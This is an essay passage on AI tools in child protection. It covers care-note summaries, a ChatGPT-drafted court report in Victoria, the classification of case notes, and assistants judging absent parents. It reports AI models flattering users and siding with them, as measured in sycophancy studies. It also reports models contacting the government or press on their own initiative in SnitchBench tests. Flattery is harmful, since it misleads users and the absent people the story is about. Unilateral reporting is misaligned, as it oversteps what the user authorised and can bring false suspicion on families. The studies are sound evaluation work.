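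Morgan compares the tool to a Dictaphone with a typist attached. The comparison fits a word-for-word transcript, but the tool also produces a list of agreed actions, which requires a judgment about what people agreed. Managers in Dumfries and Galloway check that records are personal to the family and don't look as though AI wrote them. But Bruff wants judges to be able to tell when AI helped produce a record, so they can decide how much weight to give it.

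LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* reports that AI-written summaries of care notes used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men than for women, and were more likely to omit or play down women's needs. A social worker who checks one woman's summary may miss this bias because every sentence may be true. It appears only when someone compares many summaries, which the council or the supplier should do. Bruff also mentioned evidence that transcription works less well for people with some accents or speech impediments, so the families who find it hardest to make themselves understood may get the least accurate records.

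Families seem to care whether anyone checks. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026) studied public views of the tools in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, and at the webinar Meers described an experiment with English carers. Each carer read about an assessment in which the social worker took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked the summary, or used the tool with no mention of a check. Carers rated the unchecked version much worse on nearly every question about fairness. They rated the checked version better than handwritten notes on transparency and on whether the council had enough information to decide fairly, but worse on privacy and on whether it treated the person as more than a case. The carers were imagining an assessment for help. Parents under investigation might mind a recording more, and some of Bruff's interviewees described children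 who were uneasy about the device because it reminded them of police interviews.

### The doll in the court report

The information commissioner of Victoria, Australia, found that a child-protection worker had used ChatGPT to help draft a court report (OVIC, *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*, 2024). The report was meant to help the court decide whether a young child needed protection. The child's parents faced charges of sexual offences, though not against the child, and a court had removed the child under interim orders.

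According to one passage of the report, the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. A later passage listed the same doll among the parents' strengths, as evidence that they provided "age-appropriate toys". The team manager approved the report, and it went to the court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a lawyer for the department noticed the strange language and the weak risk assessment. The department withdrew and replaced the report, and the mistake didn't change what happened to the child.

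The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year, and found signs of ChatGPT in 100 of them. This count is rough because reviewers often couldn't tell AI text from ordinary poor work, and sometimes disagreed. They thought none of the other cases had the same potential to distort the assessment of risk.

The doll passage made the parents look safer than they were, but one of the suspected examples could have done the reverse. It reads like a short story, describing a home with empty pizza boxes, stained carpets, a musty smell and mildew creeping up the walls. If a worker had typed "messy kitchen, washing-up not done" and the model had added the mildew, the parents would have faced evidence of neglect that nobody had seen.

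OVIC's explanation for the error, that language models don't reason or understand context, is out of date, and OVIC itself allowed that better models might change the risk. A current model given the whole file would probably detect the contradiction about the doll. But the worker said they had used ChatGPT partly to turn bullet points into full paragraphs, and no model can recover what a list of bullet points leaves out.

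The department also did not know how much its staff used ChatGPT. It could tell from its logs that nearly 900 employees, about 13% of the workforce, had opened the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023, but not what they had typed. When it asked them all for examples of constructive and safe use, ten replied. OVIC ordered the department to block ChatGPT and 14 similar tools for child-protection staff until November 5, 2026. It is unclear whether the department has kept the block since then.

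The department told the parents and the carer what had happened, and they said they felt anxious and overwhelmed. They still learned more about the software's role in their case than Ruth could about the AFST.

### Reading old notes at scale

Language models can also sort existing notes. *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026) tested a model on investigation narratives from a Midwestern state. A first stage picked out records that mentioned substance problems, and the model then labelled the type of substance, such as alcohol or opioids. Experts checked 900 cases and found that 92% to 100% of the model's labels were correct for several categories. The researchers ran the model on their own machines instead of sending families' records to an outside company, as the Victorian worker did.

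These figures measure whether the model read the narrative correctly. If an investigator wrongly wrote that a mother was using opioids when she was taking a prescribed painkiller, the model would label the record "opioids" and the experts would mark the label correct. This kind of accuracy is useful for counting how often a problem appears in the files, but it is much weaker evidence about any one parent.

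Judging a family's progress from case notes is harder than spotting a substance mentioned in them. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026) used a language model to classify whether case notes recorded progress towards the goals in a family's service plan, and points out that such notes can become evidence in court. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) found that language models could alert workers to useful concerns, but that tracking progress wasn't straightforward. Caseworkers were often dealing with new, more urgent problems that had made the plan's goals outdated, and they disagreed with managers about their duties. A month with no progress on a parenting class could mean that the parent refused to go, or that the family lost its home and the caseworker spent the month finding another. A model that searches only for the class would record both cases as failures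 by the parent.

### When the user is the only witness

In all these cases an agency has a file, a worker and some duty to get things right. Someone using a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude at home has none of these. Suppose a father writes that his daughter came back from her mother's flat hungry and with a bruise on her shin, and that she says her mother's new boyfriend shouts. He asks whether she is safe there and whether he should report it. The mother and the boyfriend are third parties to this conversation, just as Ruth is to the AFST.

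| | A score from the AFST | An assistant's answer about an absent parent |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the facts | County records on the household | One person, who may be part of the dispute |
| Question | Chance of removal within two years | Whatever the user asks |
| Error rate | Estimated from past cases | Unknown |
| Who checks the answer | A screener and a supervisor | The user |
| Same facts, same answer | Yes, until the developers refit the model | Not always |

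The assistant has some advantages over the AFST. It can consider the bruise and the shouting, which the AFST can't, and it can ask the father how the bruise happened. Its answer also doesn't lead to an investigation unless the father decides to make a report and a screener then agrees to investigate.

But nobody can work out how often such answers are wrong. Once the father closes the chat window, nobody records whether the girl was in danger, so there are no past cases to test the answers on. A supervisor can sometimes correct a score with facts that the model lacks, but the father has already told the assistant his side and may not notice what he left out.

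Most of the safeguards that might substitute for consent are missing too. The mother will never learn that the conversation took place, so she can't explain that her daughter fell off a scooter on Saturday.

### How readily assistants take the user's side

The Reddit forum Am I the Asshole gives researchers a large supply of one-sided accounts of quarrels, along with strangers' votes on who was in the wrong. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of these cases. (The first author, Myra Cheng, is not one of the two Chengs who studied the AFST.)

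Every post in the set had the same verdict, that the user was in the wrong, so a model that answered at random would also have cleared about half the users. The result shows that the models were bad at telling people they were wrong, but it doesn't by itself show that they favored the user.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) used a better test, with 1,000 pairs of accounts that told the same quarrel from both sides. In one pair, a fifteen-year-old was angry that their mother had gone out for drinks at a sports bar without making dinner, and the mother asked whether she was wrong to go for a much-needed night out with colleagues. A model that agreed with the forum would never clear both sides of blame, and one that guessed would clear both 25% of the time. DeepSeek's model cleared both sides in 82.3% of pairs through an API, the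 connection that programmers use, and in 43.0% on the public website. ChatGPT cleared both sides more often on the website than through the API, by 24.2 percentage points.

Klem and Peters also measured three milder habits: validating the user's feelings, softening criticism and accepting the user's framing of the problem. The table averages all four measures.

| Sycophantic responses, all four measures | Through the API | On the public website |
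|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Some of this is ordinary politeness, as Klem and Peters acknowledge, and newer models may behave differently. The gap between the columns matters because nearly all research on sycophancy uses the API, whereas a worried father uses the website or the app. For three of the four models, tests through the API would make the assistant look more even-handed than the version he uses. An earlier comparison by Kirgis and colleagues, which Klem and Peters describe, found no such gap for GPT-5, but it measured open praise in long conversations.

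The websites also didn't always give the same answer twice, so a father who doesn't like the first answer can ask again. Klem and Peters submitted each prompt three times. The verdict on whether a model had taken both sides was the same all three times in 91% of cases, and verdicts on the milder habits were the same in 76%.

Myra Cheng and colleagues also tested how a model's agreement affects the user. In one experiment, 804 people read about a quarrel and then read either a flattering or a critical AI reply. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds. Flattering replies made people rate themselves as more in the right, by 62% in the first experiment and 25% in the second, and less willing to apologise or put things right, by 28% and 10%. These replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to address that person's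 point of view. People still rated them 9% higher for quality, which gives companies a reason to keep their models flattering.

None of these experiments involved a child's safety, and they measured people's intentions, not their actions. If the effect carries over, it could lead to both false positives and false negatives. The father who is angry with his ex-partner may get support for a report that he should think about for another day. A grandmother who writes that her daughter's boyfriend is "a bit rough" with the baby, but that she is probably overreacting, may get the reassurance she is hoping for when she ought to call someone.

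Training a model to disagree more won't fix the problem by itself. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) presents a training method that reduces sycophancy and reports how often the trained models criticise users too much. A model trained to defend the absent person could tell a frightened mother to consider how her violent ex-husband feels.

### Assistants that report on their own initiative

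An assistant with access to email could bypass the user and write to the authorities itself. When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, it disclosed that the model might do this if someone told it to take initiative and showed it evidence of wrongdoing. The developer Theo Browne then built SnitchBench, which gives models tools and evidence of bad behaviour, and counts how often they contact the government or the press. *Recreating Theo's SnitchBench with LLM* (Willison, 2025) reports a 77.8% rate of contact with the government in a scenario called "boldly act". Willison argues that Claude was not unusual in contacting the authorities.

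The scenario's name suggests that the instructions encouraged bold action, so the figure is weak evidence of how an assistant would act without that encouragement. It also measures the models' willingness to report wrongdoing rather than their accuracy. The models saw evidence of wrongdoing, so the test can't show how often they would report an innocent person.

For families, the false-alarm rate matters more than the share of real cases caught. Suppose an assistant has a million conversations in which someone describes trouble in a household, and in 1,000 of them a child is in serious danger. If it reported 90% of the real cases and only 1% of the others, it would send 900 justified reports and 9,990 unjustified ones. About eleven in twelve of the reported families would face needless suspicion, and hotline staff would have to read all the reports to find the 900. No test has shown that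 an assistant could keep its false-alarm rate as low as 1% when its only evidence is one person's story.

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, argue that machines should sometimes be able to report wrongdoing, but only under rules. They reserve the word "whistleblowing" for reports about the company behind the system. They consider a report about a user closer to a doctor breaking a patient's confidence, and they want very strong protection for what people do at home. They sketch a procedure with approved channels, a check on each claim, and penalties for abuse such as false reports. A report would normally go to the company's compliance staff first, and to an auditor or a regulator if the matter was urgent or the first step failed.

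The procedure's check would struggle with an absent parent. A claim passes if it is coherent and no reliable evidence contradicts it. That can work when a claim about a company can be disproved with its computer logs. The father's account of the mother's flat would pass easily, because the conversation contains no other source that could contradict him. Slavkovik and colleagues designed the check for reports about companies, so this isn't their error, but their safeguards don't transfer to family disputes.

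### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both currently tell their models not to report misconduct to outsiders on their own initiative. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic accepts that reporting severe misconduct without permission could in principle be right once Claude has tried everything else. It tells Claude to rule this out in practice because Claude's judgment isn't yet good enough, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. The 2025 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec bars models from enforcing the law or morality on their own initiative, and gives whistleblowing as an example.

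The strongest argument for letting an assistant report suspected abuse itself is that a child may be in danger and nobody else may have heard about it. A teacher in that position would have a legal duty to report. But a teacher has usually met the child, can look at any bruises, and can be held responsible for a malicious report. An assistant has only the user's words, and it can urge the user to call a hotline, where the user could pass on most of the same information. The argument is much stronger when the user is the one hurting the child and doesn't intend to call.

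OpenAI announced in August 2025 that it passes conversations in which a user seems to be planning to hurt others to human reviewers, who may go to the police if serious physical harm is imminent. This covers a user who threatens a child, but it doesn't obviously cover a neighbour whom the user accuses.

Both documents also cover third parties more generally. Anthropic asks Claude to care about the interests of people whose instructions it doesn't follow, and not to harm or deceive them on a user's behalf. Claude should always point the user to emergency services when someone's life is at risk, even if the business that deploys it has restricted what it may discuss. OpenAI has rules against exposing people's private information, and both companies tell their models not to flatter users. The tests by Klem and Peters suggest that models find the instruction against flattery hard to follow.

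These principles leave much undecided. "Don't harm third parties" could be a reason to refuse to help accuse someone, or a reason to help protect the child next door, who is also a third party.

### A neighbour wants to write a report

Joan lives next door to Ruth, and the two have quarrelled about parking. Joan asks an assistant to write a report to the county saying that Ruth goes out drinking every night and leaves three starving children alone. She wants it to be strong enough that the county will take the children away. Ruth actually works nights while Mark is at home, but neither Joan nor the assistant knows that.

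The assistant could refuse because it can't verify Joan's claims, she has a grudge, and a false report could bring an investigator into Ruth's home and stay in the county's records. But the children might really be alone, and Joan might be the only adult who has noticed. Anyone may report a suspicion to a hotline without proving it first, and hotlines depend on neighbours doing so. Refusing also wouldn't protect Ruth much, since Joan can call the hotline and say the same things herself.

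The assistant could also write what Joan asked for. There is a reasonable case for this, because deciding which reports deserve an investigation is the screener's job, screeners are used to angry neighbours, and an assistant that edits the accusation is interfering with someone else's evidence. But an assistant that writes to order turns Joan's guesses into more confident and organised statements than she would make on a call. It may also supply details to make them convincing, as seems to have happened with the mildew in Victoria. A screener talking to Joan can ask how she knows these things, but has less reason to question them in a polished written report.

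Wording can also change which rules apply. "Three starving children alone every night" might be enough for the referral to count as severe neglect, which Allegheny County has to investigate. A screener would then have no discretion to spare Ruth an investigation, because of a word that Joan chose in anger or that the assistant chose for her.

Third, the assistant could help Joan separate what she saw from what she concluded. It would ask what she has seen or heard herself, and when, and then draft something short.

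| Joan's first version | What she saw or heard | What the draft contains |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth goes out drinking every night | Ruth's car left at about ten and came back after six on three nights | The dates and times, and nothing about drink |
| The children are alone | A child cried for about twenty minutes at two in the morning | The crying, and that Joan doesn't know whether another adult was there |
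| They are starving | Owen asked her for food twice after school | What Owen said, and on which days |

The draft is fairer to Ruth and more useful to the county. The screener can see from it that the missing fact is whether another adult is home at night, which a visiting worker can find out in a few minutes. If the children are alone, the dates and times will help establish that. If Joan ends up phoning, she can use the draft as notes, and the screener can question her.

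A serious weakness of this approach is that Joan could make up the dates. A report that separates observation from guesswork looks honest, so the assistant would have taught a malicious neighbour how to be believed. Parents fighting over custody, who have more to gain, could learn the same lesson. The assistant can't prevent this, but it can avoid making it worse by adding no details of its own and keeping Joan's uncertainty in the text. Specific lies are also easier to disprove than a vague claim that Ruth is a bad mother. Her employer, for example, can confirm that she was on shift on those three nights.

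The questions could also put off someone who was right to worry. A nervous neighbour who has to answer ten of them may decide she doesn't know enough and drop the matter. The assistant should ask no more than two or three, give her the hotline's number at the start, and tell her she can call without being certain. It shouldn't suggest that she watch the house for another week, photograph the children or question Owen, since that would delay the report and intrude further on the family. It also shouldn't tell her how likely it is that Ruth neglects her children, because it has no basis for an estimate.

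On balance, the third approach is best for an ordinary case like Joan's. Refusing to help would protect little more, since Joan can report Ruth anyway, and the third approach keeps the assistant from making the accusation worse. Nobody has tested it yet. Researchers could show volunteers a staged scene, have some write reports with an assistant and others without, and ask experienced screeners which reports led them to the truth.

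But if Joan describes urgent danger, such as a man she can hear beating a child through the wall or Katie sitting alone on an upstairs window ledge, the assistant should tell her to call 911 immediately and leave the questions and the draft for later. The dispatcher can question her while help is on its way.

The objection is that the exception could be applied so often that the rule no longer matters. A developer who fears a headline about a dead child has a strong reason to train a model to treat any crying at night as an emergency, and families would suffer when police arrived at two in the morning. A malicious neighbour would also soon learn what to type to make the model recommend an emergency call. A reasonable test is whether the child could come to serious harm before the hotline would respond to an ordinary report. A child on a window ledge clearly meets this test, while a car that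 left at ten on three nights last month does not. A child crying next door right now, in a house that Joan believes is empty, falls somewhere in between. The assistant could suggest that she first knock on the door, if it is safe to do so, because Mark may be home with Katie and there may be nothing to report. If nobody answers, it could suggest that she call 911.
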